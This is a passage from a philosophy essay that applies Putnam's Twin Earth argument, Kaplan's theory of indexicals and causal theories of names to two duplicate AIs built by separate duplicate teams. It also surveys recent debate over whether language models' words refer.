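# Twin Earth and duplicate AIs: whom would each mean by "my creators"?

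## The Twin Earth argument and two identical AIs

Twin Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of language. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam devised it in the 1970s to show that what a person's words are about depends partly on the person's surroundings, and not only on what happens in their head. If he is right, two people can be exact duplicates and still mean different things by the same word.

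Suppose two distant teams, with no contact between them, each build an AI, and the two AIs turn out exactly alike. Each produces the words "my creators". If Putnam's Twin Earth reasoning carries over to AIs, each AI's words refer only to the team that built it, even though the two are internally identical. It is harder to say whether the same holds for an AI's goals.

### Oscar and his twin

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet much like Earth, where people even speak English. They call the liquid in their lakes and rain "water", but it is a compound other than H2O, with a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, and nobody can tell the two apart at normal temperatures and pressures.

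Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet could find out what its liquid was. Oscar lives on Earth and his twin on Twin Earth, and they have the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Yet Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" already applied to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, because of how people teach such a word. Someone points at a glass and says that this liquid is water, and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that nearby speakers have mostly been calling "water". Scientists have to determine whether a new sample is the same liquid, possibly much later. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

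Putnam puts the result in terms of a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Philosophers had long distinguished a term's extension from the concept that goes with it. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out exactly the same animals through different concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* says Putnam was targeting two assumptions behind this picture, that a speaker's psychological state constitutes the meaning of a term and that meaning determines extension. He thought no notion of meaning could satisfy both, and he gave up the first.

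"Psychological state" has a restricted sense here. In everyday speech, being jealous of someone requires that the other person exist, so jealousy reaches beyond the jealous person. A psychological state in the narrow sense presupposes the existence of nobody and nothing except its subject. Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on the paper, divides the argument into a part about extension and a part about the absence of any psychological difference. With the steps written out, it runs:

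1. In 1750 Oscar and his twin are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while his twin's word is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not fix the extension of the speaker's words.
4. Words that differ in extension differ in meaning.
5. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not fix what the speaker's words mean.

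Or, in Putnam's phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The claim that Oscar's word "water" excludes XYZ rests on a judgement about an imagined case, and some philosophers do not share that judgement. The claim that the twins match has a simpler problem. Human bodies consist largely of water, so a man whose body contains H2O and a man whose body contains XYZ are not duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one of them, Twin Earth's pots are made of molybdenum, which its people call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell these pots from Earth's. Neither metal has to be inside the speaker, so the twins can still be duplicates.

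### Internalism and externalism

Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended his argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. His twin has never seen, touched or heard of water, so he has no beliefs about it. He has a belief that plays the same role in his thinking, but it is about XYZ.

In the debate that followed, reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world it is about. The content of a mental state is how it represents the world. Wide content, also called broad content, can differ between duplicates because their surroundings or histories differ. Narrow content is content that duplicates must share. Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker or thinker. Internalism is the view that the thinker's internal state fixes some or all content.

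Philosophers usually state the disagreement with the word "supervene". One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first set without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because these supervene on the arrangement of molecules, but it has a different painter. Externalism about content is the claim that a thought's content does not supervene on the thinker's internal state, just as who painted a picture does not supervene on the picture's molecules.

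Externalism therefore goes beyond the uncontroversial claim that the environment shapes what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* separates the two claims with a pair of medical examples. Radiation can cause cancer, but cancer is still an internal condition, so an exact duplicate of the patient would have it too. A mosquito bite has to be made by a mosquito, so an indistinguishable mark made by a surgeon would not be one. An AI's builders cause its internal states, but it is an open question whether being about those builders is a property like having cancer or like having a mosquito bite.

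Water is a natural kind, with a hidden chemical structure that can determine what the word refers to, but a team of engineers is not. Burge's arguments are relevant here because they don't depend on natural kinds. He imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only the joints. His belief is false. Burge then imagined the same man, unchanged inside, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including some in the thigh. There he has a different belief, which may be true. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts. If his arguments work, the content of many ordinary thoughts depends partly on external facts.

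In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers, 51.1% accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20% favoured internalism, and 29% gave some other answer. Many who accept Putnam's verdict think that Oscar and his twin also share a narrow content, in addition to the wide content on which they differ.

### Two AIs, two teams

Team B1 built the AI A1, and team B2 built its duplicate, A2. Putnam did not discuss such a pair, so applying his argument to them is an inference. Their case also needs stricter conditions than his Twin Earth story did.

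- A1 and A2 run the same program with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to an input.
- Each has received the same inputs so far, bit for bit. Whenever someone in B1 typed a question to A1, a counterpart in B2 typed the same question to A2.
- Nothing that B1 did has ever had an effect on A2, and nothing that B2 did has had an effect on A1.
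- B1 and B2 are duplicates too, with the same faces, names, memories and coffee stains.

Because the teams are duplicates, any description in purely general terms that fits B1 also fits B2. This differs from Twin Earth, where a chemist with modern equipment could tell H2O from XYZ. Examining the two teams would reveal no feature that one has and the other lacks, even though they are distinct teams. A relation singles out B1 for A1, namely that B1, not B2, built A1.

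In the argument, A1 and A2 are alike in every internal, qualitative respect, but A1's phrase "my creators" refers to B1 and A2's refers to B2. So internal state does not determine whom the phrase refers to. Concluding that the phrase also differs in meaning would be riskier, because "my" changes its referent from speaker to speaker but, on most views, keeps its meaning.

The AI case avoids two problems with Putnam's. A critic can insist that XYZ is a second kind of water and that Oscar's word always covered both, but no one can similarly claim that B2 is a second kind of builder of A1. The two AIs can also be exact duplicates, because A1 contains no part of B1, whereas Oscar's body contains water. However, the AI case requires an argument that a machine's words refer to something, which no one doubts of Oscar's because he is a person.

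The two-AI case requires two teams, working separately, to arrive at the same weights. Copying a finished model onto a second server does not meet this requirement, because both copies come from the same team. Two teams on one planet would not arrive at the same weights by chance, since a model with a billion 16-bit weights has about 10^(4.8 billion) possible settings.

### Where duplicates might exist

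Putnam's argument only requires that duplicates be possible, but some cosmologists think they actually exist. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark (2003) assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly on large scales. On these assumptions, even very unlikely arrangements of matter occur repeatedly. His crude estimate puts the nearest exact copy of any given reader about 10^(10^29) metres away. There should be a copy of everything within 100 light-years of Earth at about 10^(10^91) metres, and a copy of the whole observable universe at about 10^(10^115) metres. The radius of the observable universe is only about 4 × 10^26 metres.

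The largest figure comes from counting the possible arrangements of protons in a region the size of the observable universe. At temperatures up to 10^8 kelvin, such a region has room for roughly 10^115 protons. Each slot is either full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements, or about 10^(10^115), so a repeat is expected after searching about that many regions. Tegmark calls this extremely conservative for people, since the processes that form planets and drive evolution make some arrangements far likelier than others. The middle distance is the useful one for the two-AI case, because a match out to 100 light-years covers both laboratories. It also guarantees matching inputs for the next century, since no signal from outside could arrive sooner.

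If reference depends on history, the two sites must have the same past as well as the same present, so it is better to count histories than arrangements. Garriga and Vilenkin (2001), in *Many worlds in one*, argued that quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in a finite region, while inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, generically yields infinitely many such regions. These two claims guarantee only that *some* history repeats, although *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) reconstructs the argument as moving directly from them to the conclusion that every history repeats without end. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, add the premises needed for that conclusion: the regions develop independently, and each possible history has a probability above zero,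 so with probability 1 each occurs infinitely often.

They also make a distinction that the two-AI case relies on. They write that everything that can happen to you will happen to some qualitative duplicate of you, but this doesn't mean it will happen to *you*. They note that the distant regions share a causal origin, so the two laboratories are not causally unrelated in the strictest sense, since both descend from the same early universe. This doesn't affect the argument, because the shared origin long predates both teams and no chain of causes runs from B1 to A2.

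Knobe and colleagues call these regions "unquestionably real", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to Tegmark's *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2007), the data fit an infinite universe and strongly limit the finite alternatives, but observation has given only a lower bound on the size of space.

Quantum mechanics offers another, more disputed setting. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that when a quantum event seems to have a random outcome, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Many branches then have nearly identical contents, but most such pairs don't fit the two-AI case. If the branches split after B1 has finished its work, both AIs have the same team in their past. The branches would have to split before the builders existed and still arrive at matching laboratories, with any remaining difference somewhere that neither AI has registered. Tappenden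 (2023), in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction*, connects these pictures with Putnam's and uses both to argue that duplicates share a single mind.

### Words, goals and service

It is tempting to go from "A1 means B1 by 'my creators'" to "A1 is on B1's side". That runs together three questions:

- Whom do A1's words refer to?
- Whom is A1's goal about?
- Whom do A1's actions serve?

Even among people, the person or firm someone refers to may not be the one he wants to help or the one his work benefits. A clerk who says "my employer" refers to the firm that hired him, whether he wants it to prosper or wants only his salary. If he is careless, his work may benefit a competitor, even if he is loyal.

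The gap between words and goals can be wider in an AI. Its goal, if it has one, is a learned goal representation, which is an internal state shaped by training that steers its choices toward some outcome. Suppose that B1 rewarded A1 in training whenever its answers pleased them. The resulting state might be about B1 in particular, or about whoever fits a certain description, which B2 would fit equally well. It might also be about high scores rather than any people. In all three cases, A1 could produce the sentence "I want to help my creators", and "my creators" could refer to B1. To find out which case is real, we would need an account of what makes a learned state be about one thing and not another, which Putnam's story about pointing at a glass of liquid does not provide.

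Whom the actions serve depends on other facts, mainly where the outputs go. A1's answers appear on B1's screens, so any good they do goes to B1 first, even if A1's goal is about scores. A goal that is about B1 would also give A1 no ability that A2 lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jerry Fodor's well-known argument that twins have the same causal powers, since one gets water from the tap and the other gets XYZ only because they stand in front of different taps. Burge disputes the general principle behind this argument, but its practical point is hard to deny for two machines with the same weights. In B2's laboratory, with A2's inputs, A1 would give exactly the answers that A2 gives, and B2 could use them.

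## How the words "my creators" pick out particular people

Unlike Putnam's two planets, the two laboratories contain the same kinds of stuff. B1 and B2 both fill their kettles with H2O, so A1's word "water" and A2's word "water" both refer to all H2O, including the H2O in the other team's kettle. The two AIs also don't differ in the way Burge's arthritis example requires, because the communities around A1 and A2 use every general word in the same way. Any of the AIs' words that differ in reference must therefore be words for particular people, places or things.

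### Kinds and individuals

David Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a speaker and a possible twin could use it with different extensions, without relying on how other people use it. He counts names and natural kind terms as Twin-Earthable, but he thinks Putnam's argument does not extend to "friend", "bachelor", "two" or "and". "Creator" seems to belong with "friend". It is true of every creator, wherever the speaker is, so A1's word "creator" applies to the members of both teams. It must therefore be "my" that restricts "my creators" to one team.

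Peter Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, gives an example that is closer to the case of the two AIs than Twin Earth is. Mary and Joan go into two burger bars that look exactly alike and sit at matching corner tables. Each thinks, "This table is greasy." Mary is right, but Joan's table is only wet. The tables look the same to both women, so they are thinking about different things only because they are at two different tables.

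Carruthers defends narrow content, but he can agree that the thoughts are about different tables. He holds that Mary and Joan have two tokens, or occurrences, of the same type of thought, and that the tokens are what is true or false. Mary's token can therefore be true while Joan's is false. By the same reasoning, A1 and A2 could have the same type of thought while referring to different teams.

In *Other Bodies*, Tyler Burge (1982) takes a similar view of such cases, although he is an externalist. In his example, Alfred correctly believes that a certain apple is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, Alfred would not have noticed, and his belief would have been false. Burge thinks the belief has the same content in both situations and that Alfred merely applies it to a different apple. He does not think this tells us anything very interesting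 about minds. If he is right, swapping one team for its duplicate changes whom an AI's thought is about, but does not by itself change the thought's content.

Moving from kinds to individuals also avoids two objections to Putnam's argument. A word for a liquid has to extend from one sample to all the others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach doubted that pointing could have isolated H2O before modern chemistry. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on essentialism, roughly the view that a kind has an underlying nature that makes it what it is. Neither objection applies to a laboratory's name, because nobody has to extend it from a sample to anything else. B1's laboratory and B2's only have to be two different laboratories, and they are, because they are in different places.

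### One rule, two referents

The best-known account of words like "my" is in the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). Almost all later work on the subject develops his theory or responds to it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals*. Kaplan calls words such as "I", "my", "here" and "now" indexicals. An indexical's referent depends on the context in which someone uses the word, and the word's meaning is a rule for getting from the context to the referent. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer.

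Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is the rule itself, which the conventions of the language set and which competent speakers know. Its content is what it contributes to what someone says on a particular occasion. If two people say "I am tired today" on different days, their words have the same character but different contents. Kaplan represents both as functions:

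- Character takes a context (who is speaking, where and when) to a content.
- Content takes a circumstance (a way things are or might have been) to an extension.

Kaplan did not discuss AIs, but his account applies to "my creators" as follows:

1. A1 produces the phrase, so A1 is the agent of the context, which is Kaplan's term for the speaker.
2. By the rule for "my", the word contributes A1 itself, and not some description of A1.
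3. The content of the whole phrase therefore takes any circumstance to the people who built A1 in that circumstance.
4. In the actual circumstance, those people are B1.

For A2 the rule is the same, but the agent is A2, so the result is B2.

In the phrase "my creators", only "my" is what Kaplan calls directly referential, meaning that its referent stays fixed when we consider how things might have been. The whole phrase can pick out different people in different hypothetical cases. Suppose A1 produces the sentence "If another firm had won the contract, my creators would have been better paid." On one reading, "my" still refers to A1, but "my creators" picks out whoever would have built A1 in that case, who need not be B1.

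Kaplan describes a thought experiment like Putnam's. The twins Castor and Pollux grow up in qualitatively identical conditions, and someone makes small corrections if their brains begin to differ, so they end up in the same cognitive state. Each sincerely says that his brother was born before he was, but only Castor is right. The phrase "my brother", which has the same structure as "my creators", refers to Pollux when Castor uses it and to Castor when Pollux uses it.

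The speaker does not have to know anything that distinguishes the referent from its duplicates. In another of Kaplan's examples, a kidnapped heiress in the trunk of a car thinks "It is quiet here now." Her word "here" refers to her location, although she doesn't know where she is. Similarly, A1 needs no information that distinguishes B1 from B2, and it could not have any because it is A2's duplicate.

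Kaplan uses the twins Castor and Pollux to argue against the idea that "I" refers through a private picture each person has of himself. If Castor had such a picture, Pollux would have the same one, so neither could use it to single himself out. If the picture fit neither twin, both might refer to a third person.

None of this requires Putnam's argument. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, treats the point as already familiar. When he thinks "I have a headache", his duplicate on Twin Earth thinks the same words, and each "I" refers to a different man. He adds that it doesn't follow that the two men have different concepts of themselves. An internalist can agree, because the duplicates share the rule. Colin McGinn, in *World and Head*, makes a related point against Putnam's slogan that meanings "ain't in the head". He says an indexical's meaning has one component that comes from the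 context and another, Kaplan's character, that is in the head.

So each AI uses "my creators" to refer to its own builders. Theories of de se content, or content about oneself as oneself, try to describe the thought that the two AIs share. This difference in reference is weak evidence for externalism, since few internalists would deny it. Stronger evidence has to come from expressions that refer to B1 without relying on "I" or "my".

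### A name and its history

Suppose both teams call their laboratory "Larkfield". The AIs could not be duplicates if the names differed. Kaplan notes that if Castor and Pollux used different names for themselves, they could never be in the same total state, since one would sincerely say "I am Castor" and the other would not.

On the theory that descends from the German logician Gottlob Frege, a name refers by way of a sense, which Kaplan describes as something like a description in purely qualitative language. The name's bearer is whatever uniquely fits. The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this theory in lectures at Princeton in 1970, which became the book *Naming and Necessity*. He argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that external causal and historical factors partly determine what a name refers to. Kaplan describes the resulting picture in terms of two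 intentions. A person may intend to give something a name, whatever the word meant before, or may intend to use a name with the meaning it had for the person who passed it on. Applied to A1, the causal-historical chain would run like this:

1. The founders of B1's laboratory begin to call it "Larkfield".
2. Other people learn the name from them and intend to use it for the same thing.
3. Some of these people write documents, which become part of A1's training data.
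4. A1 produces the word "Larkfield". If its use continues the chain, the word refers to B1's laboratory.

Whether a language model can continue such a chain, given the role of intentions in it, is a separate question. If it can, A2's word "Larkfield" refers to B2's laboratory. The chain behind A2's word matches A1's chain link for link, but it begins with different founders and shares no links with it.

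Kripke said he was offering a picture of how names refer, not an exact theory, and Kaplan points out some gaps in it. Someone may have heard the name "James" hundreds of times for many different people and then use it with no particular source in mind. We can't tell from the picture which branch to follow back. The same problem could arise for A1 if its training data also mentioned a village called Larkfield. But every branch that reaches A1 begins on A1's side, because nothing B2 did has ever affected A1. We might be unsure whether A1 means the laboratory or the village, but we can rule out B2's laboratory.

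The first naming matters too, though it needs no ceremony. For Kaplan, even a passing "Hi-ya, Beautiful" can be enough. He would also let people introduce a name by description alone, such as "Newman 1" for the first child born in the twenty-first century, though he admits this is very controversial. A purely qualitative description would not work for duplicate laboratories, because it would fit both. To name theirs, B1's founders would need some contact with it, or an indexical, as in "Let's call this place Larkfield."

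On Kaplan's view, "Larkfield" is not an indexical, even though its referent depends on the speaker's history. If one person uses "Aristotle" for the philosopher and another uses it for a neighbour, Kaplan would say that they are using two words that sound the same, rather than one word whose referent shifts. "Bank" for a riverside and "bank" for a business are two words in the same way. On this view, the history of a use determines which word it is, so A1 and A2 have different words with the same spelling.

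That makes names harder for internalists than "my creators". The two AIs share the rule for "my", so an internalist can say that this rule is the meaning they have in common. But Kaplan holds that a name's character, content and referent are all the same. On that view, the AIs share no rule that would pick out B1's laboratory in one place and B2's in the other. Kaplan was tentative about this. He called his section on names the most hastily written part of the draft and was inclined to drop it. He also saw that the view fits badly with his claim that competent speakers know the character of their words, because he could introduce a name, hear it years later in a slightly altered form, and learn it without recognising it as the same word.

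### When a description fits both teams

The remaining way to refer to B1 is to describe it in general terms, such as "the people who built a system of this type", where "this type" means the complete specification of A1's program and weights. A2 is of exactly the same type, so the phrase fits both teams. The singular phrase "the team that built a system of this type" picks out neither team. According to Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, a sentence of the form "The F is G" is true only if there is exactly one F, and here there are two.

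The British philosopher P. F. Strawson raised this problem about reference in general in his book *Individuals*, and called it massive reduplication. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on the book, illustrates it with the composer Gustav Mahler. A speaker might try to identify Mahler as the Austrian composer who wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma Mahler and died in 1911. But the speaker can't rule out that someone elsewhere in the universe fits exactly the same description, however detailed it is. This is only a theoretical worry for Mahler, but the case of the two AIs assumes that such duplicates exist.

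Strawson's solution was to connect the description to something the speaker can point out. "Mahler is the author of that music now playing" refers to one man, even if someone far away wrote identical music. Kaplan's analysis of pointing helps explain why. He suggests that pointing presents a thing as the individual that looks a certain way from here now, and he notes that the same presentation may pick out a twin when made from another place. If A1 has a camera in B1's laboratory, "those people" can refer to B1 because "here" distinguishes the two laboratories, even though they look the same.

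Strawson added that we must think of all particular things as belonging to one framework of space and time, in which each has its own location. As the handout explains, he took this to be an assumption we need for experience and knowledge of the world to be possible, and he did not prove it. We also have to describe a location relative to something else. "The laboratory four kilometres north of the harbour" fits both laboratories until someone specifies which harbour, and that again requires pointing or a name.

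A description could distinguish the teams if their wider surroundings differed. Suppose the match between the two regions ends at 100 light-years, as in one of Tegmark's estimates, and a star 200 light-years from B1 has a planet that its counterpart near B2 lacks. A description that mentions the planet might then fit B1 alone. But if A2 used that description, it would refer to B1 and not to its own builders. A purely qualitative description fits the same team or teams, if any, whichever AI uses it, so it can't pick out B1 for A1 and B2 for A2.

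This holds only if both teams exist in the same world. Chalmers discusses twins who are each the only conscious being in their own possible world. Each can use "the only conscious being" to refer to himself, so the description has two referents, although Chalmers thinks it means the same thing for both twins. If A1 and A2 existed in separate possible worlds, with one team in each, "the people who built a system of this type" would likewise refer to B1 in one world and B2 in the other.

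With both teams in one world, the results are:

| Expression | When A1 uses it | When A2 uses it | What determines the referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my creators" | B1 | B2 | The rule for "my", and who built the speaker |
| "Larkfield", the laboratory's name | B1's laboratory | B2's laboratory | The causal-historical chain behind the name |
| "the people who built a system of this type" | B1 and B2 together | B1 and B2 together | Who fits the description |

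An internalist can accept the table's entries for "my creators" and for the description, because the AIs share a rule for the first and the second has the same referent for both. The dispute is about the name and any internal representation that works like one, meaning that it is about a particular thing because of its history and not because the thing fits a description.

### A hidden "here" in "water"

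Putnam thought that "water" has an "unnoticed indexical component". On this suggestion, water is whatever is the same liquid as the water around here. Twin Earth then looks like another case of one rule with two referents, which an internalist could accept as easily as the headache example. Putnam considered this reply, on which "water" has the same meaning on both planets, but rejected it. Suppose that the pronunciation of the word on Twin Earth drifts until it becomes "quaxel". The new pronunciation wouldn't change the word's meaning, so on this view "water" and "quaxel" would have the same meaning even though they refer to different liquids. Putnam found that highly counterintuitive.

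Burge replies that "water" is not an indexical. An indexical's extension shifts with context while the language stays the same. Suppose Adam, who speaks English, travels to Twin Earth, points at a stream of XYZ and says, "Water flows in that stream." If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", then "here" would refer to Twin Earth and Adam would be right. By Putnam's own account he is wrong, because there is no water on Twin Earth. Burge concludes that the Twin Earth word has a different extension because it belongs to a different language, which can happen with any word. The English word "bachelor" would not be an indexical just because some other community used "bachelor" for all and only male senators. He grants that people often introduce kind terms using indexicals, as in "This is water", but denies that this makes the terms indexical.

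For Burge, Twin Earth is unlike the example of the apples, because Adam and his twin have different concepts rather than one concept that they apply to two liquids. The twin has never come across water, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of water. If he did have it, many of his everyday beliefs would be false while Adam's matching beliefs were true, even though the two men formed them in equally good ways. The difference even affects beliefs that are not about any particular sample. If someone tells both men "Water lacks oxygen", and XYZ contains none, Adam acquires a false belief and his twin a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial form of externalism, because it is fairly obvious that a belief about a particular object depends on that object.

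These arguments do not carry over directly to the two AIs. Both laboratories have water, so the AIs are equally well placed to acquire the concept of water. The phrase "my creators" is more like Alfred's thought about the apple, where Burge himself finds one content and two objects. The indexical view of kind terms also still has defenders. *Why 'Water' is Nearly an Indexical* argues that the usual dismissals of it are fallacious, but accepts that it needs a public meaning for "water", comparable to the public rule for "I".

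We can also apply the traveller case to names. Suppose an engineer from B1 is at B2's site without knowing it. She sees a fire there and says, "Larkfield is burning." If the name meant "the laboratory called 'Larkfield' around here", she would be right. But it seems more natural to say she is mistaken, because the laboratory she has in mind is fine. This fits Kaplan's comparison of names to indexicals that speakers can take to a new context without changing what they refer to. However, the case counts only against accounts that tie the name to the speaker's present surroundings. An internalist could instead tie it to the speaker's past, with a description such as "the laboratory at the origin of my use of this name", which would still refer to B1's laboratory.

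## Whether a language model's words refer through their history

The two AIs can refer to different teams only if their words refer to something. The last link in the chain behind the name "Larkfield" is a machine. If A1 and A2 are language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, their output might be no more about a laboratory than a ship-shaped cloud is about a ship. Then the name "Larkfield" would not refer to anything when either AI produced it, and A1 and A2 would not differ in reference.

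### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may well refer. They compare two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a friend, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness. So Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

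Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one, so his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano through its natural history rather than through Luke's beliefs. Luke picked the word up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this against a common argument that a model's words cannot refer. The argument is that a model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple and receives only strings of symbols, whose form doesn't determine what they refer to. They agree about form, but point out that people produced the training text while talking about things, so its words have histories. The model has no access to those histories, but neither does Luke, who is wrong about where the history of "Peano" leads. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read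 and then outputs it, its word "Peano" may have the same kind of history as his.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano, which is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. But a sceptic can say that Izzy's human brain gives him exactly what a language model lacks.

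Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their conclusion depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way. As evidence that it does, they point out that chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does.

If they are right, A1 and A2 differ in what many of their words refer to, not only their words for their builders. Two regions similar enough to contain duplicate laboratories and duplicate training text would each have had a Peano. A1's word "Peano" would refer to the Peano in its own region's past, and A2's would refer to his duplicate.

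### What history leaves undecided

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history is enough to determine its referent. He argues that to explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to cite a difference between them. History explains why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O is part of the word's history on Earth. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen.

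Ostertag notes that chemists' own use of "water" varies, which complicates the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

The same problem arises for "Larkfield". The laboratory is part of the name's history, but so are its building and its director, so history alone does not explain why the name refers to the laboratory rather than the building. The two-AI case, however, depends on a contrast like the one between H2O and XYZ. B2's laboratory has no part in the history of A1's word, and Ostertag grants that history can explain contrasts of this kind. Neither AI's word refers unless something else, together with history, determines its referent, but if something does, his objection does not remove the difference between the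 AIs.

Ostertag thinks that when people use a name, it refers partly because they intend, as Kripke required, to keep using it for the same thing. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either is true.

### Whether reference needs an intention

Kripke's example shows why intentions seem to matter. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he has not continued the chain that leads back to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention to continue a chain can be very slight. A child who uses names successfully may have no idea what a speech community is, so at most the child has an implicit intention to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

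Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model does not need one. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, which makes his case harder to prove. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People usually use familiar names automatically. Once someone has learned a name, its reference stays the same unless they form an intention to use it differently.
2. Learning the name in the first place takes more. Something has to ensure that the learner's use continues earlier speakers' use, and in people an intention does this.
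3. In a language model, the design of the training process does it instead. During pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, it comes to use words as the writers used them.
4. A model without intentions cannot later intend to use the name differently.

So the names in the model's output refer to whatever they referred to in the training text. Koch adds that this is not true of every possible AI, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

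The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the third step. It argues that pretraining uses internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. Part of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak because the model has no special access to its own workings. The comparison with counting is also imperfect, because a count of "and" discards nearly everything about how the writers used their words, while a model has to learn a great deal about that use to predict text well. The essay itself says that training gives the model an implicit semantics. The disagreement is therefore over whether preserving patterns of use is enough to preserve reference.

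On the essay's view, a language model's names refer derivatively, through its designers' intentions. The essay describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive messages from a bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The father meant himself when he filled in a form, and the bank's staff and programmers had set up a system to handle such forms. ChatGPT's names have no direct link like this to a particular person's use of them. But its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences from human writing, just as the makers of a thermostat built it to display the true temperature.

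This too would make the referent local. If B1's engineers intend A1's word "Larkfield" to refer to what they call "Larkfield", it refers to their own laboratory. The same holds for B2's engineers and their laboratory. But *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as detailed descriptions. A purely qualitative description of B1's laboratory would also fit B2's, so only the engineers' intentions could determine which laboratory the name refers to.

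Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires intentions and that language models cannot have the right ones. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false, even though the setting strongly suggests the other meaning. So what she meant by "bat" depends at least partly on her intention. The intention can be implicit. Sita has two concepts that go with "bat", and one of them led her to speak.

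They argue that a model has nothing similar. Software first divides the text into tokens, often fragments of words, and gives each token a number. The model then represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the writer intended.

That is true only of the start of the process. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Coenen and colleagues, who found that in BERT, an earlier language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses once the model had taken the context into account. So a model can be in different internal states for the two kinds of bat. This doesn't settle whether such a state amounts to an implicit intention.

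Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same type of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, and that its vectors contain no information about which kind of data they represent. An externalist can accept this, because externalists hold that the history of the data helps determine what the vectors represent.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's output has only what they call ersatz meaning, in that readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. B1's staff would still read "my creators" on A1's screen as referring to them, and B2's staff would do the same with A2, but the phrase would seem to refer to each team only because of who was reading it.

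### Externalism without the human parts

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think externalism is the right kind of theory for AI, but that philosophers have modeled it too closely on human beings. Their main example is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550. Her bank refuses her a mortgage, and she wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness.

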